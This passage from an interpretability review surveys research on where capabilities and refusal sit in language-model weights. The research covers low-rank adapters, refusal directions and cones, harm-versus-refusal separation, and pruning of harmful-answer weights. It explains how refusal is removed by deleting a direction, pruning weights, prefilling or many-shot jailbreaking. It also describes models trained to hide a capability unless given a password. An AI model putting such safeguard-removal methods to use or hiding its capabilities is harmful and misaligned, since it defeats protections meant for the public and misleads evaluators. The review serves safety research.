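The Pᵢ are fixed random r × r matrices, and training changes only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Every matrix in the model can share the same u numbers. Morris and colleagues mostly used r = 2, so the update to each matrix had rank at most two.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, and to 95% with 120. In this method, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones that end in the right answer more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given solutions, reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. In a second experiment with harder training problems, full fine-tuning raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of this gain,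 and training 196 produced 87%.

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes. That is far too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so the ability must already have been in the frozen weights. An update this small also can't memorise a large training set. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this property of TinyLoRA to prove bounds on how well a trained model does on new problems.

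Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their baselines are consistent with this. Before any training, the same model scored 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second, which took its baselines from earlier work. Prompting and scoring therefore seem to matter almost as much as the 13 parameters.

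These results cover only mathematics, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found a similar pattern across a wider range of tasks and models. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Because these parameters were chosen at random, like the random subspaces, they can't be where the model stores the capability.

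### When low rank runs out of capacity

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, rank-one adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. The Lab's explanation is that the rewards carry little information, at most one bit per attempt when an answer is marked right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. The true amount can be much lower, because a model that never solves a problem gets the same reward every time and learns nothing from it. This kind of training therefore depends on the model already succeeding sometimes.

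Supervised fine-tuning can supply far more information, around one bit per token of text. In this setting, adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but low-rank adapters fell behind once a dataset exceeded their capacity, improving more slowly from then on.

Even so, a rank-one adapter can store a lot of new knowledge. The Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. If that holds for adapters, the rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could store about 6 million bits, enough to memorise about 6 million tokens, or dozens of books. An adapter with 13 parameters could not memorise a paragraph. The number of bits in an update is therefore a better guide than its rank to whether the model already had a capability.

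### Whether many models share one subspace

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that fine-tuning moves the weights of each type of model along roughly the same few directions. If they are right, developers could map these directions once for each type. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers (which classify images), 177 GPT-2 models and 50 versions of Llama-3-8B. For each layer, they stacked the weights of all models of one type, subtracted an average and applied the singular value decomposition.

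The 500 Mistral adapters were each trained on a different task and had rank 16, so together they could have spanned thousands of dimensions. But in every layer, 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variance. When Kaushik and colleagues projected adapters onto this shared subspace, the adapters still performed well, even on tasks left out when computing the subspace. Adapters restricted to the remaining directions performed much worse. The researchers also projected five new vision transformers onto a 16-dimensional subspace, which reduced their average accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%.

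Shared starting weights could explain much of this. All the Mistral adapters modify the same base model, and models that start at the same point and move only a short way may well move in similar directions. The full models have a more basic problem, because Kaushik and colleagues subtract one average per feature rather than one per weight, which leaves most of the starting weights in the data. Fifty lightly fine-tuned copies of the same matrix would then share the main directions of the original, whatever each copy had learned. The paper's theory also applies most directly to models with a shared starting point, and Kaushik and colleagues present it only as motivation.

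Models trained from scratch provide better evidence. Nine image classifiers with independent starting weights averaged 81.0% accuracy before projection onto a shared subspace and 77.9% after. Sets of 20 image generators and 20 models of three-dimensional shapes also still worked after projection. None of these are language models. Schiffman's three small transformers also had separate starting weights, and their cores lay in nearly perpendicular directions. This gives little reason to expect a shared subspace in language models trained from different starting weights, although it does not strictly contradict the hypothesis, because two perpendicular lines can lie in the same plane.

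A universal subspace would not make a behaviour easier to remove. If 500 tasks use the same 16 directions, they differ only in how they combine them, so deleting those directions to remove one task would damage the other 499.

### Removing a capability with rank-two adapters

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, used low-rank adapters to take capabilities away. They added rank-two adapters to the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.2-1B. This comes to about 1.4 million trained parameters, or 0.1% of the model. They also wrote 24 sets of questions on capabilities ranging from translation to moral reasoning, with 200 to 400 examples in each. An example consists of a prompt x, a right answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻, such as "chat" and "chien" as French words for "cat". Training minimises

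L = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x).

For grammar, where the answers are whole sentences, L compares the average log-probability per token of the right and wrong sentences.

The stated aim is to make the right and wrong answers equally likely, which would give L = 0, but L can fall below zero. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1, L is about 2.1. Swapping the two probabilities gives about −2.1. Training therefore rewards a model more for preferring the wrong answer than for giving both answers the same probability.

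Three penalties limit the damage to the rest of the model:

- The first is the average squared size of the adapters' output on general text, so the adapters should do little when the model reads ordinary prose.
- The second is the average squared size of the adapters' entries, which keeps the weights from growing too large.
- The third is the average absolute size of the entries, which pushes many of them towards zero and concentrates the edit in a few places.

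Dropping any one of them made the removal of translation slightly weaker and also did more harm to other abilities.

In the main comparison, each method could modify only the ten components it ranked most important for the task. SCALPEL reduced accuracy on five target tasks by 20 to 43 percentage points. The average score on new questions from all 24 tasks was 50% before the edit and 47% to 50% after it. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11.1 to at most 11.2. On indirect object identification, the best alternative cut accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104. However, the alternatives were weak baselines, because they are methods for finding important components, and Fu and colleagues turned them into edits by adding noise to those components.

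The results were more mixed when Fu and colleagues targeted each of the 24 capabilities in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Before the edits, perplexity was 11.12 and the average over all tasks was 49.7%. Seven of the targets show the range:

| Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Average over all tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 11.11 | 51.6% |
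| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.21 | 48.0% |
| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 11.05 | 51.3% |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.42 | 37.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 17.18 | 42.6% |
| Language generation | 100.0% | 77.8% | 50.60 | 41.5% |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.04 | 51.9% |

Some capabilities were much easier to separate than others. The edit against mathematical computation did not visibly lower scores on other tasks, while the one against common sense lowered the overall average by 12 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that abilities such as generating language rely on broad circuits that many tasks share. A small change in the average can hide serious damage to a single task. If the score on one of the 24 tasks fell by 50 points and the others did not change, the average would fall by only about 2 points. When removing a dangerous capability, the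 score on the most closely related harmless subject would matter more than the average.

It is also doubtful that the edited model has lost the information it needs. As with WMDP scores far below chance, a score of 0% on two-way questions suggests that the model still distinguishes the answers but now ranks the wrong one higher, which the formula allows. Some low scores may instead come from flaws in the questions, since the unedited model scored only 12.2% on one task. Fu and colleagues also report that the gap between the two probabilities often shrinks to almost nothing. For the German word for "sun", it fell from 0.923 to 0.000. The two answers may have become equally likely, but the gap would also vanish if both became very unlikely, and the model might then still rank them correctly.

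Fu and colleagues tried ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that rank 2 worked most consistently. They take the weaker results at higher ranks as evidence that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces. But an adapter of higher rank can represent every rank-2 update, so the weaker results must come from training. The results are also noisy, since each test set had only about 20 to 40 examples. For common sense, accuracy fell by 3, 21, 3 and 3 points at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8.

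*SCALPEL* includes no relearning test. Relearning is of some concern because the edit replaces each matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, so adding −BA restores the original exactly. This correction has rank two, like the edit itself, and in general a rank-r correction can fully undo any rank-r edit. An attacker who doesn't know BA still has to find a correction by training, so a method that resists relearning must make that search difficult.

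### Switching a capability and storing it

Fu and colleagues treat the size of the adapter in each layer as a measure of how strongly that layer encodes the capability. The size may only show where training could most easily disrupt the capability. Suppose a model translates a word using thousands of neurons in its first 15 layers, and its last layer writes the result to the output along one direction v. A rank-one change that blocks the last layer's output along v stops the translation from appearing, but doesn't change the 15 layers that compute it.

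In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built this kind of switch into language models by training them to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. The capability must stay in the weights, since the model has to perform well when the password appears, but it would seem to be missing in an ordinary test. Fine-tuning was the best of the methods they compared for revealing the capability without the password. Steering the activations was not effective, so a developer who tried only steering might wrongly conclude that the capability was gone.

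One way to tell the two cases apart is to measure how much a model has to learn before it performs well. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines such a measure, called excess description length. To compute it, one trains the model on a sequence of examples and adds up −log₂ p for each, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer just before training on that example. One then subtracts the same sum computed with the final model. The result estimates how many bits of useful information the weights absorbed from the data.

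For example, suppose a dataset covers 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each of which appears ten times. A model that has learned none of them beforehand has a loss of one bit on each fact when it first appears, and almost zero after that if it learns each fact at once. The final model has almost no loss on any of them, so the excess is about 1,000 bits. A second model has already learned all the facts but answers "true" and "false" where the dataset has "yes" and "no". Its loss might total 10 bits before it learns the format, so its excess is about 10 bits. Both models end up with the same accuracy, but only the first learned the facts from this dataset.

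*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to tasks including arithmetic, science questions and instruction following. Bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments confirmed that the difference depended on what the model had already learned.

The same measure could help check whether an edit has removed a capability. If a few bits of fine-tuning restore the capability, the edit only suppressed it. Needing many bits would be more encouraging but, as with the relearning test, not conclusive. Most deployed models already suppress some capabilities in this way, because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests.

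## How concentrated refusal is

Refusal is probably the best-studied behaviour that depends on only a few directions in a model's activations. Developers rely on it to stop models from sharing dangerous knowledge, so it matters whether such a concentrated behaviour can be a reliable safeguard. Researchers first identified a single refusal direction and have since found several. They have had less success finding weights that serve only refusal.

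### One direction in many models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream, now known as the refusal direction, that controls whether the model refuses. Editing it out of a model disables refusal and has little effect on most other abilities. Adding it makes the models refuse even harmless requests. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

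Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient, but they tested sufficiency less strictly than Schiffman did, because they added the direction without deleting everything else. The direction also doesn't account for all refusal. With their default standing instructions in place, the edited Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to 4% to 23% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 78% to 84% for Qwen models.

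The finding seems to extend beyond transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention layers. A single rotation maps a transformer's refusal representation into Falcon-Mamba's activation space, where it still controls refusal. Schiffman's cores similarly recurred across models in different coordinates.

### Cones of refusal directions

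Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many directions control refusal, and that they form cones. A cone here is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are perpendicular directions and none of the λ's is negative. In a plane, for example, two perpendicular directions give a quarter of the plane. The λ's can't be negative because moving backwards along one of the directions would weaken refusal.

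The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check that directions throughout a cone control refusal, they sampled 256 directions from each cone. The weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models. A plausible reason is that larger models have more dimensions in their residual stream, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Even in the smaller model, five dimensions are about 0.3% of the total.

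A cone probably reflects more than one underlying direction. If refusal depended only on a direction r, and the relevant activations lay along r, deleting another direction b would remove a share (r·b)² of the signal. For five perpendicular directions, these shares add up to at most 1, so at least one of the five would remove a fifth of the signal or less. Such a small reduction probably would not reliably stop refusal.

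However, perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction perpendicular to the original one that also controls refusal, but deleting either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore used a stricter criterion, under which two directions are independent only if deleting one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting it and still affected refusal, although each additional one had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting several of them together had a larger effect than deleting one. This is fairly good evidence for more than one mechanism, but the search used the same target answers for every direction, so the mechanisms may overlap more than the criterion suggests.

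The original direction also affects more than refusal. Deleting it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 3 to 8 percentage points in seven models. Deleting the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found lowered scores by 2 to 4 points, so part of the original drop came from the choice of direction.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to danger. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy. The others covered requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete or unanswerable questions, and harmless requests that the model mistakenly refuses. Cosine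 similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Despite these differences, steering along almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of each group whichever direction the researchers used. Steering therefore made the model refuse more without making it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

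The directions changed the style of the refusals. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that the model is not human. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a large number of learned features, only a few of them active at a time. A small core of features was active in all kinds of refusal, and a longer list was specific to particular styles or subjects. Simple arithmetic shows how such a core could produce the results. Suppose each direction is an equal mixture of a shared direction c and a part of its own:

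dᵢ = (c + sᵢ)/√2,

where c and all the s's are perpendicular and have length one. The cosine similarity between any two of these directions is ½, in the middle of the typical range. Steering along any of them pushes the activations along c with about 71% of the full strength, so all of them cause refusal. But deleting one removes only half of any activity along c, and the remaining half may still be enough for the model to refuse.

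The deletion results fit this account. In Gemma, deleting the direction for any single kind of refusal ended at most 14% of refusals in a mixed test set, while deleting one computed from all 11 kinds together ended 81%. Combining the kinds would strengthen what their directions share and average out the rest. However, deleting the direction for ordinary safety refusals ended only 2% of refusals in Gemma, surprisingly few given what Arditi and colleagues found in related models. The figures probably depend a good deal on the prompts and settings.

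### Judging harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Researchers had often assumed that the refusal direction represents harmfulness, because it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper tested this using cases in which a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. After the formatting tokens that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. For example, when a model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for harmless requests at the second. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness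 and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the directions have different effects. They gave the model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

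This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a word of refusal. For harmful requests, where the right answer is "Certainly", the refusal direction pushed the answer to "No" as well, so the direction may favour negative words whatever the question. In a comment on the post announcing *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction's effect may be shallow, producing words of refusal directly. It remains unclear whether the models have any deeper concept of declining.

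Other models show a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harm and refusal directions diverge in certain layers in five model families, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm is easiest to detect in the middle layers of a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanies refusal is largest in the late layers and nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. This could explain why the model refuses less consistently in some languages even though it detects harm about equally well in all of them.

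The training history of OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes versions saved during training, suggests that representing moral content and refusing requests have different origins. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) identified a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content. This subspace formed during pretraining, and its position was stable by the end. Safety training then rotated it once, by about 40 degrees, but left its structure intact. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, about twice what one would expect by chance, so safety training seems to have built most of the refusal direction.

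Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of this subspace between closely matched requests. Copying more of it changed the model's moral judgements further, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at about the effect of a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the subspace. Deleting the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing but barely changed its moral judgements.

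These causal results come from 42 pairs of requests in one model, which initially refused only a quarter of the test requests. In a similar test, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depended on moral content more broadly. Joad and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that pretrained models already refuse some requests, and which suggests that safety training amplifies an existing mechanism. So it's uncertain how much of refusal is generally created by safety training. The separation between detecting harm and refusing has stronger support, since several groups have found it in different models.

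### Safety in a small share of the weights

A direction in activations does not show which weights produce refusal. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for general tasks. These made up about 3% of all weights. A similar search over ranks instead of individual weights gave a share of about 2.5%. Removing either set made the models comply with most harmful requests, while they kept most of their general ability.

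These percentages understate how much of the model refusal uses, since the 3% excludes most of what refusal shares with other abilities. Removing the weights that matter most for refusal, without sparing those that general tasks also need, reduced the smaller model's average accuracy on general tasks from 58% to about 35%. Refusing a request also requires understanding it, which presumably depends on much of the model.

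Because this region is small, one possible defence is to freeze it while users fine-tune the model. Wei and colleagues tested this on the smaller model, using ordinary, harmless instructions, which weaken refusal even though nobody intends it. After training on 100 examples, the model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. Freezing the two thirds of the weights most important for safety reduced this only to 89%. Freezing helped more after 10 examples, reducing the rate from 53% to 23%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new paths around the original mechanism, in which case freezing that mechanism would do little to preserve refusal.

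### Why the weights may have no safety subspace

Several other defences assume that safety training changes the weights along directions of its own, so that a developer could protect those directions or filter later updates against them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the weights of each pretrained model from those of its aligned version, which has had the developer's full training in helpfulness and safety. They also produced versions trained more narrowly on safe answers. They then took the singular value decomposition of the resulting update and used its k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. These directions span the candidate safety subspace, and P = UUᵀ projects onto it.

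The first of four tests compared training on maths with training on harmful answers. For each resulting update Δ, they kept only PΔ, the part within the candidate subspace, and measured the share of the update's squared size that remained:

‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖².

The subspace held about the same share of harmful training as of maths training, and neither share was larger than for random subspaces of the same size. If the subspace were specific to safety, the share for harmful training should have been larger than for maths training.

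The part that remained had more effect than an equally large part from a random subspace, in both useful and harmful training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions raised maths accuracy from 47% to 53%, compared with 50% for random directions. The harmfulness score, which runs from 1 to 5, rose from 1.55 to 1.80, compared with about 1.65 for random directions. The strongest directions of safety training therefore amplified both useful and harmful learning, and Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along them simply have large effects. The pattern was less even in Llama-2-7B, where the strongest directions raised the harmfulness score by 0.60, compared with 0.17 for random directions, but raised maths accuracy by 4 points, compared with 3.

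The second test was closer to what a defence would have to do. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing the strongest directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

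These two tests could have failed because the candidate subspace was the wrong one. The third therefore compared the updates with each other. If Q and R are matrices whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one, spanning subspaces of k and l dimensions, their overlap is

‖QᵀR‖²/min(k, l),

where ‖QᵀR‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it averages max(k, l)/d. Safety training and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways, so a shared safety subspace should give their updates a high overlap. But this was never the highest overlap. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and after the narrower safety training, the useful and safety updates did.

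The fourth test applied the same measure to activations. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from maths problems. This does not rule out a refusal direction, because the measure compares only the spans of two sets of activations, not where the activations lie within those spans. Suppose that every harmful prompt has an activation of +1 along v and every harmless prompt has −1. Both sets span the same line, so their overlap is 1, even though the sign of the activation separates them perfectly.

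The overlap measure can also miss a single important direction. If two 100-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their overlap is only 0.01, which is less than the average of about 0.024 for random subspaces of that size in a 4,096-dimensional space. Ponkshe and colleagues chose their subspaces to capture most of the variation in the activations, but Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 is in the lowest tenth by variance. A direction like that could control refusal without appearing in such a subspace.

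The results for weights concern a different question from the one Arditi and colleagues answered. Safety training has to teach a model both which requests to refuse and how to refuse them, presumably by adjusting weights that many tasks use. The resulting update can span directions useful for almost any kind of learning, even if it affects refusal through one direction in the activations. Ponkshe and colleagues similarly argue that a refusal direction gives control over one particular model but does not show that any subspace encodes only safety and survives further training.

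Wei and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. The ranks most important for safety were also important for general ability, and they found the small region only after separating the two. Such a region can exist even when the strongest directions of a safety update are not specific to safety. But the freezing experiment suggests that finding it does little to protect refusal from fine-tuning.

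### A gate over capabilities that remain

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) show in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that refusal leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions with and without the four answer options. The models often refused when the options were missing, but almost never when they were included. With the options, the models answered questions they had mostly refused about as accurately as questions they had never refused. Deleting the refusal direction hardly changed which letter the models chose, so the direction does not seem to contain any information about the answer.

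In Llama, the probability of the right letter rose sharply in the middle layers, while the refusal signal stayed weak. When the attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter were disabled, the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, although the effect is small and was weaker in Qwen. A high WMDP score therefore doesn't show that a model will answer direct questions, and a model that refuses every direct question about biological weapons may still have all the knowledge that the benchmark tests.

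Refusal is therefore best understood as a gate. The model's knowledge and its ability to recognise harm come largely from pretraining, and safety training adds a mechanism that determines whether the model answers. This mechanism can be compact because its output is a yes-or-no decision, even when the answer itself would draw on a large part of the model.

Concentrated refusal is a weak safeguard against anyone who holds the weights. A small change can disable it, and the attacker does not have to teach the model anything about the dangerous subject. Refusal that occupies five dimensions instead of one is only slightly harder to disable. Spreading it more widely might help, and Wei and colleagues suggest making the weights behind it harder to isolate. *HARC* proposes tying refusal more closely to the detection of harm, so that an attacker can't easily suppress one without the other, but neither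 approach would remove the dangerous knowledge from the model.

The separation between the two signals is more useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal harmfulness signal, and they used this signal to build a detector. On harmful requests disguised by persuasion, the detector was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. A company could block any request the detector flags, even if the model would have answered it, but someone who has downloaded the model can run it without the detector.

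## Whether harmful capability is as concentrated as refusal

Disabling refusal lets a model answer a harmful request, but other parts of the model produce the answer. If those parts were also small and separate, a developer could remove them, and an attacker who got past refusal would gain very little. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by setting individual weights to zero. In models with safety training, zeroing very few weights greatly reduced harmful answers, but the models seem to have kept much of the knowledge behind those answers.

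### Choosing which weights to zero

Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP) needs two sets of examples. One contains harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, with answers from a copy of the model whose refusal the researchers had disabled. The other contains ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers used 412 examples of each.

For each example, the loss is L = −log p(answer | request), so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to give that answer. Each weight w then gets the score

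I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w,

averaged over the harmful examples. Setting w to zero changes the weight by −w, and so changes the loss by about −w · ∂L/∂w, or −I(w). If the score is negative, zeroing the weight should make the harmful answers less likely. If it is positive, the weight suppresses harmful answers and should stay.

On the ordinary examples, the method uses the absolute value of the score, because it aims to protect any weight with a strong influence in either direction. It lists the weights with the most negative harmful scores, crosses off those with the highest ordinary scores, and zeroes the rest. In this toy case with five weights, the list has three places and the method protects two weights:

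| Weight | Value | Slope of harmful loss | Harmful score | Ordinary score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.01 | zeroed |
| b | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.60 | kept |
| c | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 0.02 | zeroed |
| d | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | kept |
| e | 1.5 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.30 | kept |

Weights a, b and c have the most negative harmful scores, but b also has one of the two highest ordinary scores, so the method zeroes only a and c. This should raise the harmful loss by about 0.6, which cuts the probability of the harmful answer to about 55% of what it was. The ordinary loss should change by at most 0.03. Zeroing b as well would raise the harmful loss by another 0.3, but could change the ordinary loss by 0.6.

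In Llama-3.1-8B, the candidates made up 0.004% of the weights, and the protected set made up 0.07%. Orgad and colleagues ultimately zeroed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, so at least three quarters of Llama's candidates must have been in the protected set. As with the safety weights that Wei and colleagues found, the small percentage leaves out most of what the behaviour shares with other abilities.

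### What pruning did to harmful answers

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier, scored each answer from 0 to 1, with high scores only for answers that were both willing and specific. The hardest test combined two attacks, disabling refusal and prefilling the answer with the opening words of a compliant reply, which the model then had to continue.

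On AdvBench requests set aside for validation, pruning cut the harmfulness score under this combined attack by 92% to 97% and lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by no more than 10 percentage points. These figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the settings that worked best on those same requests. On HEx-PHI, a separate collection, Llama's score fell by only about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.13, and the one with 32 billion scored 0.46.

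Most of the other attacks did little against the pruned models. Translating requests into other languages and adding a role-playing instruction raised the unpruned models' scores to between 0.15 and 0.34, but pruning reduced these scores by more than 99%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant complies, worked better against the pruned Llama model. With 256 exchanges, the pruned model scored 0.24 and the original scored 0.43, but with 16 exchanges, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original.

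Pruned models often went back to refusing, even after a prefilled opening. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer, so pruning did more than increase refusal. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect, and zeroing the next weights on the list worked less well.

General ability fell slightly. On TriviaQA, accuracy dropped from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The largest drop was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused too much. A developer who looked only at standard benchmarks would have missed the effect on harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some that models learn to refuse. Llama refused 2% of these questions before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models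 still answered most of them, but often apologised first.

The weights also matter for more than one kind of harm. Orgad and colleagues pruned using examples of one kind, such as malware, after removing any that also involved a second kind, such as privacy violations. In almost every pairing, this substantially reduced harmful answers of the second kind. Writing malware and writing hate speech require very different knowledge, so what they share is probably not specialist knowledge and may be closer to a general ability to carry out harmful requests.

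### Few weights, but many layers

In one respect, producing harmful answers is clearly less concentrated than refusing. The researchers zeroed the weights whose removal disables refusal, but only within five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of each model. This disabled refusal as thoroughly as zeroing those weights in every layer.

The same search failed for harmful answers. In Llama, matching the full effect required zeroing the selected weights in half of the layers, and zeroing them in any quarter of the layers fell well short. In the two Qwen models, even half of the layers was not enough. Producing harmful answers therefore seems to lack the bottleneck that refusal has.

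The small number of weights also doesn't show that a low-rank change would be enough. For Llama, 0.0005% to 0.001% is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights, or about 180 to 360 in each of the 224 attention and MLP matrices if they are spread evenly. The change to each matrix could then have a rank in the hundreds. The rank could be much lower if the weights cluster in a few rows or columns, but the pruning results don't show whether they do.

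Orgad and colleagues describe the pruned weights as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. Zeroing all the other weights makes the model collapse, because writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, factual knowledge and other general abilities. Schiffman's algorithmic cores had to be both necessary and sufficient, but sufficiency is much easier to achieve when a core is kept in one layer and the rest of the model still runs. The pruned weights are better described as a weak point in producing harmful answers than as the place where a model stores the ability.

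### How safety training makes harmful answers separable

Pruning is much less effective on models without safety training. With prefilled answers and at most a 5-point loss in TriviaQA accuracy, it reduced harmfulness by 92% in instruction-tuned Llama but by only 48% in the pretrained version. It reduced harmfulness by about 93% in the pretrained Qwen models, but these already refused 40% to 48% of the requests, so their pretraining data may have included examples of refusal.

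OLMo-3's checkpoints, saved at successive stages of training, show the change within one model. After pretraining, the model went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, and then reinforcement learning. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness under the same 5-point limit. The researchers ran the harder test only on the last three checkpoints.

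| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction with prefilling | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 37% | – |
| Mid-training | 46% | – |
| Long-context training | 70% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

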